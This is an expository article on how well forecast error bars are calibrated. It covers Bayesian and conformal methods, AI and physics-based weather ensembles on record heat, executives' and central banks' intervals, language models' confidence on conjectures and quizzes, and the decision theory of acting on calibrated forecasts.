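A Bayesian forecaster starts with a family of models, each with its own parameters θ, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over θ before seeing any data D. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the parameters that predicted the data well:

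P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ).

The forecast is the average of all the models' predictions under these new weights. Its variance is the average variance within the models (aleatoric uncertainty) plus the variance between their central predictions (epistemic uncertainty).

Suppose a river model is always off by the same unknown amount, on top of chance errors with a standard deviation of 1 foot. The forecaster's prior for the offset is a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2 feet, so the first forecast needs a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 feet. Four floods then crest an average of 1.5 feet above the model's predictions. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster now estimates the offset at 1.4 feet, with a standard deviation of 0.5 feet, and so raises the next forecast by 1.4 feet and reduces its standard deviation to 1.1 feet.

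A forecaster who had been almost certain that the model was unbiased, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 foot, would raise the forecast by only 0.2 foot after the same floods and state a standard deviation of 1.0 foot. If the true offset is 1.5 feet, this forecaster's 90% error bars cover only 65% of crests. Data from more floods would eventually outweigh the bad prior, but they would not correct a wrong assumption about the model's form. If the offset grows with the flow, as it can when forecasters extrapolate a rating curve, a model that assumes a constant offset can be fitted to a hundred ordinary floods and still produce narrow error bars that miss the crest of a record flood.

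A Gaussian process applies the same reasoning to whole curves. Its prior includes a kernel, a formula for how quickly two cases become uninformative about each other as they become less alike. Far from the data, the forecast returns to the prior's mean and width, so the error bars widen on unfamiliar cases by an amount the kernel determines.

Rudner and Toner explain that exact Bayesian inference is not feasible for modern neural networks, and approximations lose its guarantees. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a network many times with random parts switched off and uses the variation in its predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes dropout's intervals as too narrow on inputs that differ from the training data. In Chavare's crash tests, however, dropout's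 error bars covered the simulated movement at every time step. They were almost twice as wide as the ensemble's and may have been wider than necessary, and dropout's predictions were less accurate.

A network can also output a standard deviation σ alongside its central prediction μ. For an outcome y, training then minimises the penalty

log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term discourages wide error bars, and the second discourages errors that are large compared with σ. For a group of similar cases, the penalty is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. The network therefore learns where its training examples were noisy, but it can't learn the right width where it had no examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) adds that the formula assumes outcomes follow a bell curve, which they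 usually don't, so σ might be unreliable even with unlimited data.

Designers can train a model to widen its error bars. In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) trained a world model, a learned model of what happens next, with a penalty that encourages its variance to grow the further ahead it predicts. It is reasonable to expect uncertainty to grow with time, but an unfamiliar situation can arise at any point in the future.

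Bayesian error bars are right only if the family of models contains a good description of the world, and either the prior is reasonable or there is enough data to outweigh it. Error bars from a learned variance are right only if the distribution of outcomes has the assumed shape and new cases resemble the training examples.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about the model with an assumption about the data. In its split version, the forecaster chooses an acceptable miss rate α and follows four steps:

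1. Fit a model f to some of the past cases.
2. Use it to predict the n remaining, "held-out" cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error q.
4. For a new case x, issue the error bar f(x) ± q.

Suppose the model's errors on nine held-out floods, in feet, were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.2, 2.9 and 4.1. An 80% error bar uses the kth smallest error, where k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth error is 2.9. If the model predicts a crest of 49 feet, the error bar runs from 46.1 to 51.9 feet. A 90% error bar uses the ninth error and runs from 44.9 to 53.1 feet. A 95% error bar would need a tenth error, which does not exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite 95% error bar requires at least 19 held-out cases.

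Conformal prediction requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this as every order in which the cases could have appeared being equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

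The proof of coverage is short. The forecaster fitted the model without using any of these n + 1 cases, so if the cases are exchangeable, their errors are too. Assume that no two errors are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, and

P(rank ≤ k) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If the new error's rank is k or lower, the error is no larger than q, so the outcome falls inside the error bar. Ties can only increase the coverage. The proof does not depend on the quality of the model, because a bad model produces large errors and therefore wide error bars.

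The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out cases as well as over new cases. With nine held-out floods, the true coverage of an 80% error bar varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With a thousand, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

In this simple form, every case gets an interval of the same width. To vary the width, the forecaster can divide each error by σ(x), a rough estimate of how difficult the case is, before sorting, and then issue f(x) ± q·σ(x). Another variant, conformalised quantile regression, takes a model's estimates of the lower and upper ends of the interval and moves both by the same distance. The proof still holds however good or bad the estimate of difficulty is, but it guarantees only average coverage.

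Exchangeability can fail because of how data are held out, even when the world hasn't changed. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, each with many records. When they held out whole engines, the 95% error bars from split conformal prediction covered 96% of outcomes on new engines. When they held out individual records instead, the model had already trained on other records from the same engines, so its held-out errors were smaller than its errors on new engines. Coverage fell to 90% overall and to 78% in the worst-covered range of remaining life.

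A conformal error bar contains the outcome at the stated rate, on average, if the new case is exchangeable with the held-out cases used to set its width. Spring seasons in a changing climate are not exchangeable, and neither are outcomes that change because people react to the forecast, though some conformal methods adjust their widths as outcomes arrive.

### Recalibration and human judgement

A forecaster with error bars of the wrong width can correct them using held-out cases. A common method multiplies every stated standard deviation by

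s = √(average of (error / stated standard deviation)²).

A forecaster who states 1 foot when the errors have a standard deviation of 2 feet gets a multiplier of about 2.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of error bars on networks that predict the pressure and friction of air on a car's surface. The networks were trained only on fastbacks, cars with a sloping rear. On new fastbacks, 95% error bars from a Gaussian process covered 90% of outcomes, those from an ensemble covered 68%, and those from dropout covered 51%. Scaling the error bars by multipliers fitted on 100 other fastbacks brought all three to about 95%. Most of the width of the Gaussian process's error bars came from a learned variance. The part of the standard deviation that came from distance to the training data was only about a tenth the size of the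 total.

Multiplying every error bar by the same number leaves their relative widths unchanged, so it cannot correct a forecaster that gives wide error bars to easy cases and narrow ones to hard cases. It also works only as long as errors stay in the same proportion to the stated widths.

People can recalibrate their own judgement in a similar way. Someone whose 90% ranges contained the answer in only 12 of 20 cases should make them about twice as wide, if the errors are roughly bell-shaped. This requires numerical forecasts and clear outcomes that arrive soon and often, as with daily rain but not spring crests. The adjustment is right only if the next question is about as hard for that person as the ones they practised on.

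### Which error bars widen on unfamiliar cases?

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They tested each method on cases like its training data, then on unfamiliar ones, such as concrete older than any in the training data or a power plant on its hottest days. All the error bars were meant to cover 95% of outcomes. The table shows averages for eight of the methods.

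| Method | Coverage on familiar cases | Coverage on unfamiliar cases | Average width on unfamiliar cases, as a share of the full range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 56% | 31% |
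| Bayesian neural network (approximate) | 96% | 54% | 29% |
| Split conformal prediction, constant width | 96% | 48% | 22% |
| Decision trees with a learned variance | 88% | 40% | 15% |

The Gaussian processes' error bars widened most, but not reliably. On data from a ship's engine, one kernel gave error bars that covered every outcome but were useless because they were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Performance on familiar data could not show which kernel would work on unfamiliar data. Choosing kernels that way reduced coverage on the engine data to 80%, but raised it from 8% to 48% on data about heating buildings.

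Deep ensembles tended to give wider error bars to forecasts with larger errors, so a planner could have used the widths to decide which forecasts to double-check. But the bars were too narrow, and the 95% bars contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

Error bars from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of thresholds, did not widen in some tests, because both the prediction and the error bar stay constant beyond the last threshold. Trees trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% predicted the same heating load at 40% glazing as at 25%, and their error bars covered only 2% to 4% of outcomes. The constant-width conformal method and conformalised quantile regression both used tree models in this study, so their low coverage partly reflects the trees. With only seven datasets, the researchers found no consistent ranking of the methods by overall interval quality.

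Tangsali and colleagues also found that error bars widened too little when they switched from fastbacks to estate cars. The ensemble's pressure errors grew by 35%, but its predicted uncertainty grew by only 11%. Errors and uncertainty grew by 24% and 4% for the Gaussian process, and by 18% and 3% for dropout. The recalibrated ensemble's error bars still covered 95% of outcomes on estate cars, compared with 91% for the Gaussian process. In a harder test on wings at angles outside the training range, typical errors were 4.7 times the recalibrated standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2 times for dropout.

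Other work supports using ensembles to warn of unreliable predictions more than to set accurate widths for error bars. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), disagreement among three networks that outlined brain tumours rose by 31% on badly blurred scans, while a single network's confidence barely changed. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble was the best calibrated of the methods tested on photographs, but heavy image corruption raised its expected calibration error from 0.007 to 0.206. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that five networks gave hardly better uncertainty estimates than one when making predictions about graphs, such as a map of who knows whom, on either familiar or unfamiliar data.

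Weighted conformal prediction, one of the 12 methods that Lawal and colleagues tested, gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one and returns an infinite interval when too few do. On the five datasets where new cases lay outside the training range, it returned an infinite interval 98% of the time. That result is sensible, but it leaves the planner to decide without a usable error bar.

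Even this safeguard depends on new cases looking different from the training data. In one dataset, models learned to estimate carbon monoxide levels from the readings of a low-cost air sensor on an Italian street, using data from March to November. In winter, almost every individual reading stayed within its earlier range, but the relation between the readings and carbon monoxide had changed. The Gaussian process's 95% error bars covered only 69% to 74% of outcomes in each month from December to March, and tests on data from before December had shown no sign of the problem.

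## How often do published error bars turn out to be right?

Weather services, companies and central banks have issued error bars for long enough that researchers can count how often the outcome fell inside them. The results vary widely. Some weather ensembles now give almost exactly the right chance of record heat. Finance executives' 80% intervals contain about a third of outcomes. In one test on unsolved mathematical problems, a language model's stated probabilities implied that it would find 54 solutions, but it found nine.

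### Record-breaking heat

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of air temperature forecasts for the world's land throughout 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. One is a 50-member physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The other two are ensembles of about the same size from WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, which are neural networks trained on past weather. Both networks are newer than 2022, so their forecasts were made retrospectively from that year's starting conditions.

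A temperature counted as a record if it was higher than any at the same place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. In 2022, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all 50 members of the physics ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. Someone who prepared for the hottest member would have prepared for too little heat in those cases. For WeatherNext 2, the share of records hotter than every member was 9% to 17%.

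Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records in this way, because selecting the hours that turned out hottest also selects hours that were hotter than anyone had reason to expect. A fairer test compares the number of records that occurred with the number that the forecast probabilities implied, since this doesn't select cases by their outcome. In forecasts made three days ahead, 148 records occurred for every 100 that the physics ensemble implied, compared with about 97 for every 100 that WeatherNext 2 implied.

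| Forecast | Share of records above every member | Records that occurred per 100 forecast, three days ahead | Improvement in Brier score for records over the raw physics ensemble, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| Physics ensemble after statistical correction | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 97 | 24% |

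The physics ensemble was also too narrow on ordinary days. At short range its spread was only 65% to 70% as large as its errors required, rising to about 88% at five days, and outcomes fell above all its members far more often than below them. For London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the models gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead, but as the day approached, the physics ensemble narrowed around a temperature that was too low. At both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member was cooler than the record that followed.

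Weather services usually adjust an ensemble based on its past errors before using it, a step called post-processing. Wessel and colleagues tested a common version, which replaces the ensemble with a bell curve for each grid cell and forecast range. The curve's mean is a linear function of the ensemble's mean, with a seasonal adjustment, and its variance is a linear function of the ensemble's variance. They fitted both functions to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

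The adjustment fixed much of what was wrong with the physics ensemble on ordinary days. Three days ahead, it improved the ensemble's average CRPS by 14%, compared with 17% for WeatherGen and 25% for WeatherNext 2. It also cut the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to the level of the best AI model. But it did so partly by making records look too likely, which a count of those misses alone would not reveal. Only 72 records occurred for every 100 that the adjusted forecasts implied. A city that opens cooling centres whenever the chance of a record passes some threshold would have opened them too rarely with the raw ensemble, which put too little probability in the hot tail, and too often with the adjusted forecast, whose bell curve put too much there.

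These figures use the European Centre's own analysis of each hour's weather as the truth. An analysis blends measurements with a model, and another widely used one, ERA5, often has different records. The European Centre's analysis contains 795,818 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI models had a much smaller lead, and at some hours the physics ensemble predicted records better.

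Thermometers at 5,778 weather stations provide a more direct test. The AI models again did better, but 50% to 52% of station records lay above every member of their ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Part of the gap between forecasts and station readings arises because the forecasts describe grid cells up to 28 kilometres across, and a thermometer in a valley or on a hot street can differ from the average of its cell. An error bar that is right for the cell may therefore be too narrow for a hospital manager, who needs to know the temperature at the hospital.

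The study contradicts earlier work, including a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which found that AI models underestimated record heat. Wessel and colleagues argue that much of this apparent weakness came from using AI models that forecast a single number instead of a distribution. A model trained with squared errors learns to output the average of the possible temperatures, which is milder than the extremes. The earlier comparisons set that average against one run of a physical model, which can reach an extreme because it represents a single possible future. This explanation seems right for the study's results, but they cover only one year, 2022, and temperature is a smooth variable. It remains open whether AI models can forecast cyclones or downpours beyond anything in the historical record.

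### Executives and physicists

Each quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked US finance executives what the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would return over the following year. They gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), compared more than 13,300 of these intervals with the market and found that only 36.3% contained the actual return.

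The number of forecasts makes this result look more solid than it is. Executives who answered in the same quarter were all predicting the same return, and the returns for neighbouring quarters overlap, so ten years of surveys contain only about ten separate outcomes. One of those was the crash of 2008. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 executives in the early 2008 survey gave an interval that contained the next year's return of −47.2%.

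Even in the calmest quarters of the survey, only 59% of returns fell inside the intervals, so a crash can't account for all the misses. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of the market's actual one-year returns spans 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave an interval wider than 42.2 points. Such narrow intervals would be reasonable if the executives could predict the market, but the misses show that they could not.

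The executives' central forecasts were right on average, but their intervals were too narrow. In the longer record that Boutros and colleagues studied, which runs to 2018, the average forecast and the average return were both 5.0%. Annual returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, and the average interval was 14.3 points wide. If returns follow a bell curve, an interval of that width around the average return contains about 32% of them, close to the 31.5% that the executives' intervals contained over the whole period.

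The executives lowered the bottom end of their intervals when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, so their intervals missed the actual outcome most often when uncertainty was highest. Those who were overconfident about the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, although Ben-David and colleagues do not conclude that the narrow intervals caused this.

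Physicists have also underestimated their errors, though less severely. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared historical measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, better ones, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. Repeating a measurement can't reveal an error that shifts every reading the same way, so physicists have to guess how large such an error might be. An ensemble's spread similarly leaves out the errors its members share.

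### The Bank of England's fan charts

Institutions can also make error bars too wide. For years the Bank of England published its forecasts of inflation and economic growth as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread around a central path. Inflation should fall in the darkest band 10% of the time and somewhere in the fan 90% of the time. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, based the fan's width on forecast errors from the previous ten years, then adjusted it by judgement. In February 2003, for example, it widened the fans because of the threat of war in Iraq.

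The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) compared the Bank's fan charts with actual outcomes. The central half of the fan should contain 50% of outcomes. For inflation, it contained 15 of 24 outcomes (63%) one year ahead and 18 of 22 (82%) two years ahead. If the fans had been right and the forecasts independent, the probability of 18 or more hits out of 22 would have been about 0.2%. But two-year forecasts issued a quarter apart cover mostly the same period, so the 22 forecasts span only three or four separate stretches of time, and Bank staff warned against firm conclusions.

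The inflation fans were most likely too wide because inflation had become much steadier since the mid-1990s, while the ten-year record of forecast errors still included more volatile years. As those years dropped out of the record, the width of the inflation fan almost halved between 1998 and 2005. The committee widened its fans for near-term growth, which had been too narrow mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures.

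Bank of England staff did not accept that the inflation fan charts should have been narrower. They could not yet explain why inflation had been so stable, so they could not tell whether the stability would last. Their caution looks better after 2022, when inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the typical error of its one-year inflation forecasts at 0.6 points for 2015–19 and 3.7 points for 2022–25.

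If a forecaster had set 90% error bars from the 2015–19 errors alone, assuming a bell curve, the bars would have extended about one point either side of the forecast and contained only about a fifth of the outcomes in 2022–25. This example doesn't measure the coverage of the Bank's own fan charts, which used a longer record and the committee's judgement. Other forecasters would have needed wider error bars too, since neither they nor the alternative models that Bank staff tested were clearly more accurate on inflation over the decade. The staff attribute about half the peak error to energy prices that rose after the forecast, and most of the rest to other global shocks.

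In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) judged the Bank of England's inflation fan charts relatively well calibrated and its growth fan charts less so. Their own statistical method did better in some respects, especially in the tails. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and said the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention, as MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reported. He recommended that the Bank drop them and publish alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all his recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*.

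The change has since gone further. The Bank of England's February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* still contained a central projection, which most of the committee regarded as a reasonable baseline, alongside scenarios. Alan Taylor notes in his speech *Central reservations* that the April edition had no central forecast, only three scenarios. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former committee members defend the approach as suited to very uncertain times.

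Scenarios may well explain the risks better than a shaded band does, but nobody can check the calibration of a scenario without a probability. A company deciding how much to pay for protection against high inflation also has to estimate that probability itself.

### Language models

A language model will state a probability for almost any question, including questions about its own abilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. In August 2026 the researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations, including only those it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving in one or two focused sessions. The model then stated a probability for each conjecture and spent about three weeks working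 on them, using web search, computation and several copies of itself in parallel.

The researchers removed eight problems that had already been solved and five with faulty or unclear statements. On the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, and the researchers had every solution checked by computer.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved |
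|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always saying 50%. Always saying 10% would have scored about 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues explain the overconfidence partly by the fact that the model often found a plausible way to reduce a conjecture to a smaller problem and then treated the reduction as nearly a proof. The attempt at the problem with the highest probability, 90%, ended in inequalities that the model could not prove.

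The probabilities were still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 would mean no ability to rank). The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would therefore have done well to start with the problems rated most likely to be solved, without relying on the probabilities themselves.

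Nine successes are not much evidence for a ranking, and they were not all independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. The ranking also improves the probabilities only modestly. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate in its band would lower the Brier score to about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for giving every problem the overall rate. Even this comparison favors the bands, because it uses rates known only afterwards.

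The model itself chose the problems it gave the highest chance of success, which tends to favour those it has overestimated. A mathematician who brought it their own problem might therefore see a smaller gap between stated and actual success. The study also has no data on problems that the model would have given a 5% or 20% chance.

Language models have done better on other tests. For *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the first author wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. Some required precise arithmetic or picturing objects in motion. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a street kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and stated the probability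 that their answer was right.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but some newer models did worse than older ones.

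One volunteer working against the clock is weak evidence of how well people perform. Although the two scores were nearly equal, the volunteer was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini had an advantage because the score depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence, and it answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the volunteer's 70.5%. If each had stated their own average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Varying the confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 0.04 and the volunteer's by 0.10.

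Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup and stored the forecasts before the results were known. Each forecast gave the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win. When the researchers compared the average of the seven models' probabilities with the results, they found deviations in several probability ranges but no consistent tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Averaging probably hid little difference between the models, because their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943.

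With web search two hours before kick-off, the best model had a Brier score of 0.497, and the bookmakers' odds had 0.498. (This version of the score adds up the errors for all three results, so giving each result a one-in-three chance scores 0.667.) Some of this accuracy may have come from the bookmakers' odds, because the models' written reasons mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often when they could search the web. A day before kick-off, web search improved the average score from 0.535 to 0.512. Even without it, the models did much better than equal chances. But 104 matches are too few to tell which models are better.

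Results are worse for forecasts of scientific discoveries. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. The models were often good at picking the method that would make an advance possible, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, every model's accuracy was close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Every model also expected advances later than they came, on average by about five months for one model and 36 for another. Wu and colleagues also report substantial overconfidence. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, but results differed far more between tasks than between the best models on any one task.

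### Does feedback improve the widths?

Feedback is the obvious explanation for these differences. WeatherNext 2 learned by minimising the CRPS on past weather, which penalises a wrong width as well as a wrong centre. Bookmakers who misjudge the chances lose money within days. Feedback seems to help weather forecasters too. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that American forecasters' stated chances of rain came close to the observed frequencies, and those forecasters soon learned whether it had rained. A physicist may wait decades for a better measurement, and a language model asked about unsolved conjectures has hardly any record of its own attempts to learn from.

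But comparing fields can't establish that feedback is the cause. Hot days and football matches also recur under much the same conditions, whereas each financial crisis or unsolved conjecture is in many ways new. Forecasters might do better on repetitive events even if they never learned the results.

Following the same people over time is more informative, and Boutros and colleagues did this with the finance executives. When the return fell outside an executive's interval, the next interval was wider by about 2 percentage points, from a starting width of 12.3. That was far too little, since an interval based on the market's history would be 40.6 points wide, which would take 14 misses to reach at that rate. The widening also faded, from 3 points after an executive's first miss to nothing by the ninth. Executives whose early intervals were furthest from calibrated learned least, widening them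 by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those who started closest. Coverage fell to 24.0% in the surveys after the middle of 2011.

Boutros and colleagues show that this pattern fits someone who starts with a wrong belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. An executive who is sure that returns vary little will treat a large miss mostly as bad luck, as Dawid's coherent forecaster does. Each further year of data makes the executive more certain, so later misses change the executive's belief less. Forecasters can also become more overconfident after their forecasts come true, as Deaves, Lüders and Schröder found in a 2010 study of German stock-market forecasters cited by Ben-David and colleagues.

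Training people to forecast may work better than leaving them to learn from their misses. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that training volunteers in probability improved their calibration and resolution. The volunteers also had scores and clear deadlines, which a finance director making a ten-year investment lacks.

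Frequent scoring improves error bars only if someone uses the scores to adjust their widths. Meteorologists compare the raw physics ensemble with the actual weather every day, but its spread was still much too narrow near the ground, because a physical model doesn't adjust to its past errors. Post-processing makes that adjustment, but it is fitted almost entirely to ordinary days, so it fixed the average error and still overstated the chance of a record by more than a third.

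Feedback can also be out of date. The Bank of England used its errors from the previous ten years to set the width of its inflation fans, which stayed too wide after the economy had settled down. A five-year record would have narrowed them sooner, but by 2021 it would have consisted largely of small errors from quiet years, just before the largest misses in decades.

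## If error bars are calibrated, should a planner act on them as given?

If forecasts are fully calibrated and a planner knows nothing about each case beyond the forecast, the planner should act on them as given. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast then does at least as well on average as any other way of turning forecasts into actions, whatever the planner's utility. Both conditions seldom hold in practice. Planners often know things the forecaster doesn't, and when there are many possible outcomes, nobody has enough data to establish full calibration.

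### Why best response is optimal

Let f be a forecast that gives a probability to each possible outcome, Y the outcome, and u(a, y) the utility of action a when the outcome is y. Full calibration means that in all the cases with the same forecast v, outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities in v. If the planner takes action a in those cases, its expected utility is therefore

E[u(a, Y) | f = v] = Σ v(y)·u(a, y), summed over the outcomes y.

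The left side is what the planner really gets on average, and the right side is what it calculates by taking the forecast as true. Best response picks the action with the largest right side, which must also have the largest left side. This holds for every forecast v, so no rule from forecasts to actions has a higher average utility. (The proof assumes that the action doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes.)

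The result goes back to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the 1990s. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls its two benefits "no regrets", meaning the planner could not have used the forecasts better, and "no surprises", meaning the planner gets the average utility it expected.

Suppose a town can put up a temporary flood barrier for a week at a cost of 10 units, and a flood without the barrier costs 100. The barrier is worth putting up if the chance of a flood is above 10%. A calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance in four weeks out of five and a 40% chance in the other. With two forecasts and two actions, the town has four possible rules for when to put up the barrier.

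| When the town puts up the barrier | Average cost per week |
|---|---|
| Only at 40% (best response) | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Always | 10 |
| Never | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 |
| Only at 5% | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 |

A neighbouring town whose barrier costs only 3 units should put it up every week. Both towns can use the same forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what either town's barrier costs.

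The theorem compares ways of using a forecast but doesn't guarantee that the forecast is useful. If a calibrated forecaster gives the long-run average of 12% every week, the best response is to put up the barrier every week, at a cost of 10 instead of 6.

### When the planner knows more than the forecast

In a 2024 post on the blog Statistical Modeling, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects to the slogan that calibration is all a planner needs. The theorem assumes that the planner sees only the forecast, and she writes that under this assumption the result can seem to "border on tautological". But organisations often keep a human expert in charge because they think the expert has information that isn't in the model. A doctor, for example, can talk to the patient.

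Ignoring such knowledge can be expensive. Suppose the town's engineer can see whether ice has jammed the river, but the forecaster can't. Among the weeks with a 5% forecast, one in ten has an ice jam. The chance of a flood is 32% in those with a jam and 2% in the others, which averages to 5%, so the forecast is still calibrated. If the town follows the forecast and leaves the barrier down, the average cost in weeks with a 5% forecast is 5 units. If it puts up the barrier in those weeks only when there is an ice jam, the average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 units. Over all weeks, the average cost falls from 6 to about 4.2.

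The engineer shouldn't discard the forecast either. Among weeks with a 5% forecast, ice jams occur in 64% of those with a flood and 7% of those without, so by Bayes' rule, seeing ice raises the chance of a flood from 5% to 32%. The engineer needs a record of both rates to calculate this. If the forecaster had already used reports of ice, the engineer would be counting the same evidence twice. Hullman leaves open whether experts in most fields have information that models lack. An engineer who is wrong about the ice pays for barriers that the town doesn't need.

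Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, separate the cost of miscalibration from the cost of lumping unlike cases together, which they call grouping loss. In the town's case, let t be the threshold for putting up the barrier (10%), c the true frequency of floods after a given forecast, and L the damage from a flood (100). Miscalibration costs

L·|c − t| if the forecast and c are on opposite sides of t, and nothing otherwise.

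If floods followed 15% of the forecasts that gave a 5% chance, for instance, leaving the barrier down would cost the town 5 units more than putting it up. If floods followed only 20% of the forecasts that gave a 40% chance, the error would cost nothing, because the town would still be right to put up the barrier.

Grouping loss is harder to estimate because it depends on how many of the true probabilities lie on the other side of the threshold from the forecast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound it using the variance, G, of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. If c is below t, the planner loses at least L·(G − c·(t − c)) compared with a planner who knew every case's true probability. For the weeks with a 5% forecast, G is 0.0081, so the loss is at least 0.56 units, and the actual loss is 2.2. In tests on language tasks, the researchers used these bounds to identify when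 a model needed further training because recalibration would leave most of the loss.

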